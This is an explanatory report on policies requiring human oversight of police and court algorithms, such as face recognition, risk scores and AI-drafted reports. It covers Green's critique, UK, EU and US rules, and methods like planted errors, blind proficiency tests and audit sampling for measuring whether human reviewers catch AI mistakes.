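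In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other documents from around the world and found that 20 restrict solely automated decisions. Green criticizes this approach because the restriction rarely applies to police and courts, whose decisions nearly always involve a person already. Green also warns that an agency that does automate a decision can try to escape the restriction by having someone approve every output without reading it.

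European guidance on the GDPR requires human oversight to be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's data protection regulator doesn't count it as human involvement if a person has merely "rubber-stamped" the result. Some guidance also treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. The agreement rate alone is a poor test, because an analyst who receives 100 matches, 99 of them correct, should agree with 99.

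The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way around the rule in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the agency could avoid the rule by pointing to the lender, which might know little about how the agency had calculated the score. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

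The judgment concerned credit, but the directive for police has similar wording, so lawyers could make the same argument about a risk score. They would have to show that officers or judges rely heavily on the score. Frequent agreement with it, as among Spanish police using VioGén, wouldn't prove this on its own. An experiment that hides the score in some cases, as the Wisconsin bail trial did, would give a court much better evidence.

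### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Under the UK's current test, set by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The test covers police as well as businesses. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend or what they must look at, though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

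This test concerns the officer's part in the decision, not whether the decision is right. An officer who clicks "approve" without looking at anything should fail it, but one who studies two faces for five minutes and wrongly concludes they belong to the same person would probably pass.

Police can withhold the usual safeguards for solely automated decisions, such as telling the person about the decision, if this is necessary, for example, to protect an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable, though it may already have taken effect by then.

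### State and local rules in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law on police AI, so the rules depend on the state or city. Washington State's 2020 law requires "meaningful human review" when agencies use facial recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Unlike most such laws, it defines the term, as review by one or more trained people with the authority to change the decision. Agencies must also test the software in operational conditions before using it for such decisions, but they don't have to test the reviewers.

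Washington also forbids police to use a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland's 2024 law specifies that police must have additional evidence that they obtained independently. Detroit's settlement has a similar rule for arrests. These rules protect against look-alikes better than a second comparison of the faces does, if courts don't accept a line-up or another photograph as independent evidence.

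Other rules govern the face search rather than the match it returns. Tracol notes that local police in Virginia can run a search without a warrant if they reasonably suspect someone of a crime. New York City's biometric privacy law doesn't apply to the police at all. Several cities have banned police from using facial recognition, so no check is needed, but police also lose the leads it would produce. California's law on AI-written reports requires the officer to sign for the facts, so it mainly determines who is responsible for an error.

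### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green argues that laws like these assume an ability that people mostly lack. The documents that call for "meaningful" oversight tend to require a reviewer who can overrule the system, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information. Green compares each of these aims with the research and finds that people can usually overrule the system, but often do so when it is right. Explanations of how the system works can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training and instructions to verify the output reduce automation bias but don't remove it.

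The task itself is part of the difficulty. Agencies adopt a system because it is more accurate than their staff in some respects, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Finding those mistakes can be harder than making the original decision.

Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes flawed systems look safe enough to use. One example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Loomis* judgment of 2016, which allowed judges to consider a COMPAS risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, since there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and the court's worries about errors and bias still apply if it may.

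Oversight can also shift the blame to the people who use the software. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the companies behind the software blamed its users. The police chief said facial recognition hadn't failed and blamed "a horrible investigation". Green replies that the police leadership and the companies had chosen to use a poorly tested system, while the detective had no control over its accuracy. The chief had also admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret, because at most one person on a candidate list can be the right one, so most of the list is always wrong.

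The evidence since 2022 supports much of this, but "people cannot oversee algorithms" is too broad a conclusion. Lay people using an accurate face-matching system did worse than the system alone, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic study made worse predictions than the algorithm. But fingerprint examiners almost never repeated each other's false positives, and the London officers who spoke to wrongly flagged people arrested none of them. Green also mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of their risk tool's errors. People do much better when they have the skill for the task, or evidence the machine didn't have.

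### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, would require an agency to justify a system in writing before using it. Green doesn't want to remove people and let the systems decide. The proposal would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the system was. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the system is.

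| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy system | Mainly people, with the system only where research shows it helps | People alone |
| More trustworthy system | Mainly the system | Mainly people, with the system only where research shows it helps |

If people are to work with the system, the agency also has to show that the combination works. Developers would test it first on lay people, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who will use it. The agency would adopt the system only if these tests suggested that decisions improve and that reviewers can do what the policy requires, and it would keep monitoring both afterwards. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models this step on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the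 council's approval for surveillance technology.

This would reverse the usual order, in which an agency announces that a person will check every output and later learns from a lawsuit how well the checks work. But a small police force can't run its own experiments, laboratory results may not carry over to a busy office, and voters or councillors may approve a bad system. Green's default of leaving the decision to people also has risks. Witnesses and detectives misidentify strangers without any software, and nobody makes a police force prove their accuracy before relying on them. A fair test would therefore compare the proposed arrangement with what the force does now.

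### Accountability, reasons and appeal

A good reply to Green is that catching errors is only one reason to want a human decision-maker. A named person can answer for the decision, explain it and defend it on appeal, even if that person rarely notices the machine's mistakes. Green partly agrees, accepting that individual justice needs human judgment when a decision involves ethics or context.

The strongest point in the reply is that a human reviewer can give reasons. Three years after the Michigan examiner picked out Robert Williams, his lawyers asked her why, and her answer showed that she had relied on resemblance. They would have learned much less from a similarity score. But the benefit depends on the reviewer explaining the decision or leaving a record of it. The FBI's official verifier in the Mayfield case left no notes and declined to be interviewed, so investigators had only his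 name and his conclusion.

An appeal helps only people who know what to challenge. US authorities have routinely failed to tell defendants about face searches. Sweden's draft law on live recognition requires police to notify people they have identified or located in a criminal investigation, with exceptions, including for secrecy. The Swedish government saw no need for a similar duty in its proposal on recorded images. Even a successful appeal can come too late. Angela Lipps spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and she would not have been jailed if a reviewer had caught the error.

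Accountability is harder to judge, because the person who signs may not control what went wrong. An analyst can answer for a careless comparison, but usually doesn't choose the software or the match threshold, or decide that one person should review 60 lists a day. If the law holds only the analyst responsible, Green's worry about scapegoats is justified. The Kentucky ruling, which let a suit against a detective go ahead, gives officers a reason to be careful but has little effect on decisions about software, thresholds and workload.

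A law could deal with this by requiring the reviewer to sign for the comparison and give reasons, and a senior official to sign for the threshold, the workload and the evidence that reviewers can do the job. Anyone the police wrongly arrested could then question both of them.

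## How an agency can find out whether its checks work

An official who signs off on a series of checks needs evidence that reviewers catch errors. Most agencies keep records of what reviewers approved and rejected, but those records don't show which outputs were wrong.

### What ordinary records can't show

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject. If two units each review 1,000 suggested matches and reject 20, both have an override rate of 2%.

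| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong matches among the 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong matches rejected | 18 | 15 |
| Correct matches rejected | 2 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 15% |
| Wrong matches accepted | 2 | 85 |

Unit A has good software and careful reviewers, and Unit B has neither, but a manager who sees only the override rate can't tell them apart.

Waiting for complaints doesn't help much either. A missed error usually becomes known only when someone is cleared, and the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams took almost five years to become public. An agency that knows of no errors may still have made some.

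Records can still show that reviewers differ. CSAFE's *Latent Print Comparison and Examiner Conclusions* (2020), from a US research centre on forensic statistics, covers a year of casework at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police. One fingerprint examiner reported a possible match in 13.3% of database searches and another in 27.1%. A gap that large is worth investigating, although the two may have had different kinds of cases and the figures can't show who was right.

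Written reasons make overrides easier to assess, as long as staff aren't afraid to give them. Corrections1, a website for prison staff, describes two officers who wrote notes not much longer than "gut feeling". Another facility had once used a similar form to build a disciplinary case against a coworker. The two officers' notes improved after a supervisor explained that the agency was looking for patterns and wouldn't punish a well-reasoned override.

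### Planting known errors

An agency can estimate its catch rate most directly by slipping outputs it knows are wrong into the normal flow of work and counting how many the reviewers stop. A face recognition unit could search for a volunteer whose photograph isn't in the database and pass the closest look-alike to an analyst. The unit should also plant some correct matches to measure how often analysts wrongly reject them.

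Suppose the unit plants 100 errors and reviewers catch 60. The estimated catch rate is 60%, but another 100 errors might have given a slightly different result. A common formula for the 95% interval, the range that allows for this kind of chance, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share caught and n is the number planted. The result is 60%, give or take about 10 percentage points. The formula is unreliable for small numbers, so the table uses the Wilson interval, which is slightly more complicated.

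| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 57% to 63% |

A unit that plants only ten errors can't tell whether its reviewers catch most errors. If it plants 100 and divides them among ten reviewers, it can estimate its overall catch rate, but ten errors each are too few to rank the reviewers.

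The interval accounts only for chance. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will be too high no matter how many errors the unit plants. The estimate can also be too high if reviewers learn what planted errors look like or warn each other about them.

The main drawbacks are the time it takes to make realistic tests and the risk that one gets treated as a real output. The system should reveal each test as soon as the reviewer decides, and stop the output from going any further. Schools shouldn't plant a false gun alert in a live system, because armed police could respond if someone misses the cancellation, as happened at Kenwood High School. They can test their safety staff on recorded footage instead.

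### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have planted errors for years, using software that adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real bags for screeners to spot. This gives screeners more to find, which should make them less likely to miss rare items, and lets the airport measure how many of the planted pictures they catch.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake threats projected into X-ray images of baggage. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

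The 88% may be too high, because some of the images looked fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and estimated that 34% had a visible flaw or showed something unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it added the threat to a bag. A screener who learns to recognise bad editing can score well without getting better at finding real guns.

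The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had trouble collecting its test results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, found that nearly 14% of airports submitted none in the 2013 fiscal year. TSA officials blamed new X-ray machines that couldn't run the test software and older ones that couldn't upload results automatically. GAO has since marked its recommendation on the missing data as implemented.

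The TSA also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items. At first, local TSA staff ran these tests. According to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*, screeners did worse when outside contractors took over the tests at 40 airports, which suggested that the earlier pass rates had been too high. Some airports had struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

Fortune (2015) reported that in separate tests, undercover Homeland Security staff got weapons or fake explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including the machines and the pat-downs, so the result isn't comparable with the 88%. Still, the contractors' results are a good reason for police to give this kind of testing to someone outside the unit who doesn't benefit from a high score.

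### Few police tests of reviewers

Published catch rates for police or court staff who review AI outputs are hard to find. Police departments that use Axon's Draft One can, with almost no effort, have it plant obvious mistakes, such as a mention of a flying squirrel. But *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) also covers departments that don't disclose their use of the tool.

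Checks on AI traffic cameras would be easy to test properly. In Queensland, Australia, AI examines photographs of drivers for mobile phones and unfastened seatbelts. Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists human review among the safeguards. The AI cuts the number of cases that people review by 98%, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The state could add to the review queue old photographs of drivers who turned out to be holding a wallet, and count how many the reviewers mistake for phone users. It would also have to sample photographs that the AI didn't flag to find out how many offences the AI misses.

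### Blind tests at the Houston laboratory

In a blind proficiency test, an examiner works on a made-up case without knowing it is a test, so the result estimates how well the whole process works on an ordinary day. Most forensic laboratories use open tests, in which examiners know they are being tested and may take more care. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on blind samples than on open ones.

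Houston's quality staff, who work separately from the examiners, create the evidence, invent a suspect and submit the request in the name of a consenting police officer. By 2018 they aimed to submit tests equal to 5% of each section's monthly caseload. Between September 2015 and December 2018, they submitted 973 tests. The laboratory completed 901 of them in that period, all satisfactorily.

Examiners recognised 51 of the tests. Some came with forms filled out in suspiciously neat handwriting, and one included a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. The laboratory gave a gift card to anyone who spotted a test and charged $1 for a wrong guess. Examiners had to explain what gave the test away so the quality staff could make the next one more realistic.

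Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff. Supplies cost a few hundred dollars a year or less in most sections, but those for blood samples cost almost $29,000 in 2018.

The fingerprint tests come closest to a test of people who review AI outputs, because examiners judge candidates from a computer search. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021) reports on 376 prints in 144 test cases. Examiners made no false positives, and missed only two matches when the search had returned the right person. But the right person was among the top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time, so most matches were missed because the search hadn't returned the right person. The laboratory wouldn't have learned this by testing only its examiners.

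In roughly 200 of the searches, everyone in the top ten was the wrong person, and the examiners accepted none of them. That is a good result, but the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per search. The laboratory also searched only a local database, which would contain fewer close look-alikes than a national one.

The results of the gun tests depend heavily on how the laboratory scores them. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 51 cases, examiners never wrongly linked two items to the same gun or wrongly ruled out a link. But the laboratory accepts "inconclusive" as a satisfactory answer if the evidence justifies it. Of 143 comparisons between items from different guns, examiners ruled out a link in 37 and called the other 106 inconclusive. "Inconclusive" may be the right answer for a damaged bullet, but it doesn't clear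 a suspect whose gun wasn't used. An agency should therefore publish how often its reviewers give each answer.

In one test of a laboratory's checks, the supervisor and the analyst both missed a ticked box on the form that came with some drugs. The tick meant that the packaging needed fingerprint work. The laboratory now has a third person look for the tick, but that person can overlook it too. Software that created the fingerprint request automatically would be more reliable.

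### Re-examining accepted outputs

Planted errors show how reviewers handle test cases. To estimate how many real errors reviewers miss, an agency can investigate a random sample of the outputs they accepted.

Suppose analysts receive 1,000 matches, accept 900 and reject 100. Investigators re-examine 100 of the accepted matches and find that 4 are wrong, which suggests about 36 wrong matches among the 900. They also follow up all 100 rejected matches and find that 54 were wrong. The estimated catch rate is 54 out of 90 wrong matches, or 60%. But 4 errors in 100 is consistent with a true error rate among accepted matches of about 1.6% to 9.8%, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 79%.

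This method takes more work per case than planting errors, because somebody has to find out the truth. For a face match, that means looking for corroborating evidence, not just comparing the faces again. The agency should report how many cases remain unresolved.

A small sample can also miss rare errors. If 0.5% of accepted matches are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none. An agency can look for more errors among the riskiest matches, such as those from blurred images, but it should report those results separately. A unit could cheat by choosing easy cases or tidying up the files before the audit, so someone outside the unit should draw the sample without warning.

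### Recording judgments before and after the AI's

An agency can measure how the AI influences its reviewers by recording their judgments before and after they see its output. Suppose analysts reject 75 of 100 planted wrong face matches on their own, but only 60 after they see the software's output. Seeing the output has reduced their correct rejections by 15. The final catch rate of 60% alone wouldn't show whether the analysts were bad at comparing faces or had trusted the software too much.

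In real cases, the agency may not know who was right, but it can still count how often people change their minds and in which direction. If an analyst always switches to the software's answer, the analyst's check adds nothing.

Each case takes a little longer because the reviewer has to answer twice. Answering first may also change how people use the AI's advice, as it did in the experiments by Kokje and colleagues. Reviewers can defeat the measurement by always entering "unsure" or by looking at the AI's output early. To prevent early looking, the software should hide the AI's output until it has saved the reviewer's first answer.

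### Timing reviews

An agency can time reviews with almost no extra work, because most systems already record when a reviewer opens and approves an output. The agency can use these records to find reviews that were too short to be real checks. For example, an officer who approves a report on three hours of video a minute after receiving the draft almost certainly hasn't compared the draft with the video.

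A long review proves much less. The reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else, and people can look at everything and still miss an error, as they did in the experiment with the circuit-board robot. If managers set a minimum time, some reviewers will just wait before they click. Timing is more useful for spotting overload, for example when the typical review gets much shorter as the caseload grows.

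### What official guidance asks for

In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) expects organisations to log every override with the reason, give reviewers a manageable caseload and document how they test the system, including the sample size and the acceptable error rate. It lists "mystery shopping", in which someone deliberately gives reviewers misleading information, only as an option. An organisation could therefore meet the expectations without measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch.

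The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* mainly covers tests of the software. It tells forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much testing others have done, and to try it with a few users before full adoption. The outputs must not affect the public during that trial, so a force could safely plant errors then to see whether its checks catch them.

An agency can also use tests of the software to check its reviewers. If 5% of a tool's matches are wrong and reviewers reject only 1% of all matches, the reviewers are catching at most a fifth of the errors.

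In the United States, the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) recommends that agencies record every override with its reason and regularly publish how often overrides happen and why. It also recommends a pilot of at least six months for systems that pose a substantial risk, and a full reassessment every year. Its requirements include tracking error rates but not testing whether reviewers catch known errors. Without such tests, a published override rate could make Unit B look as good as Unit A.

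### Reducing review in stages

Recidiviz, a US non-profit that makes software for prisons and probation services, starts by checking everything and reduces human review only when the results are good enough. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes these phases for a tool that writes up officers' meetings with the people they supervise.

| Phase | Officers using the tool | Weekly limit | What Recidiviz's reviewers check |
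|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 20 meetings | Everything, within two working days |
| 2 | Up to 5 | 50 meetings | Everything, while a second AI system also checks it |
| 3 | Up to 10 | 200 meetings | 10%, including everything the second system flags |
| 4 | Up to 20 | None | A sample, while the second system checks everything |

Reviewers grade errors by the harm they could do. Recording that someone uses drugs when they said they don't gets the worst grade, and assigning an action item to the wrong person gets a milder one. Recidiviz moves to the next phase only if both kinds of error are rare enough, and goes back a phase if errors rise and stay high. Inagaki doesn't give the thresholds or any results.

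From phase 3, the checks depend heavily on the second AI system. If reviewers check 20 meetings a week and 0.5% of notes contain a serious error, they would find about one every ten weeks in a purely random sample. Recidiviz could plant errors in the notes to find out how many the second system catches.

Recidiviz checks every note in the first two phases, so it could also count how many of the serious errors the officers had already corrected. That would show how often officers catch real errors in everyday work, which police and courts badly need to know.

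### What to log and disclose

Defence lawyers can challenge a series of checks only if they can reconstruct it. For a face match, the police would need to keep at least the following.

| Stage | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Search | The original probe image, any edited version, the software version, the database and the threshold |
| Result | The whole candidate list with scores, including the people nobody chose |
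| Each check | Who did it and when, what they had already seen, what they concluded and why |
| Investigation | The evidence for and against the match |
| Court | What police told the prosecutor and the judge about the match |

The lawyers can use the full list to look for someone else who fits the description. The record of what each reviewer had seen shows whether a second opinion was blind.

The 1963 US Supreme Court decision *Brady v. Maryland* requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that suggests the defendant may be innocent. Stanley asks whether this evidence includes the first AI draft of a police report. Axon said it chose not to store first drafts to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers. California's rule on keeping first drafts matters because a court can't order anyone to hand over a draft that no longer exists.

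Even a list of AI-drafted reports can be hard to get. When EFF investigated Draft One in 2025, the logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but little else about the draft. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could find more than 3,000 such reports because each contained a searchable disclosure. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they couldn't produce a list. If the software were found to have often mistranscribed a particular phrase, they would struggle to find the affected cases.

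The defence should also be able to see reviewers' test results. Hundl and colleagues say that blind tests give examiners data to support their testimony. But poor results would help the other side, so an agency may be tempted to set easy tests. Lawyers should therefore ask who made the tests, how hard they were and how many the reviewers recognised as tests.

### Looking for similar errors

When an agency finds an error, it should correct the case and tell the defence, then look for other errors with the same cause. If an analyst has been accepting weak likenesses, someone should re-examine that analyst's other matches. If the errors began with a software update, the agency should check the outputs produced since then. In the earlier audit example, 4 of the 100 sampled matches were wrong, so about 32 of the 800 accepted matches that nobody has re-examined are probably wrong too.

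Someone also has to make sure the agency acts on what it finds. Zenko criticises TSA headquarters for not requiring airports to carry out the recommendations from its covert tests, or tracking whether they did. A police force could assign each recommendation to a named official with a deadline, then test again to see whether the catch rate has improved.

The search should include closed cases. Someone who pleaded guilty may not know that AI was used in the case, so the agency can't wait for that person to complain.
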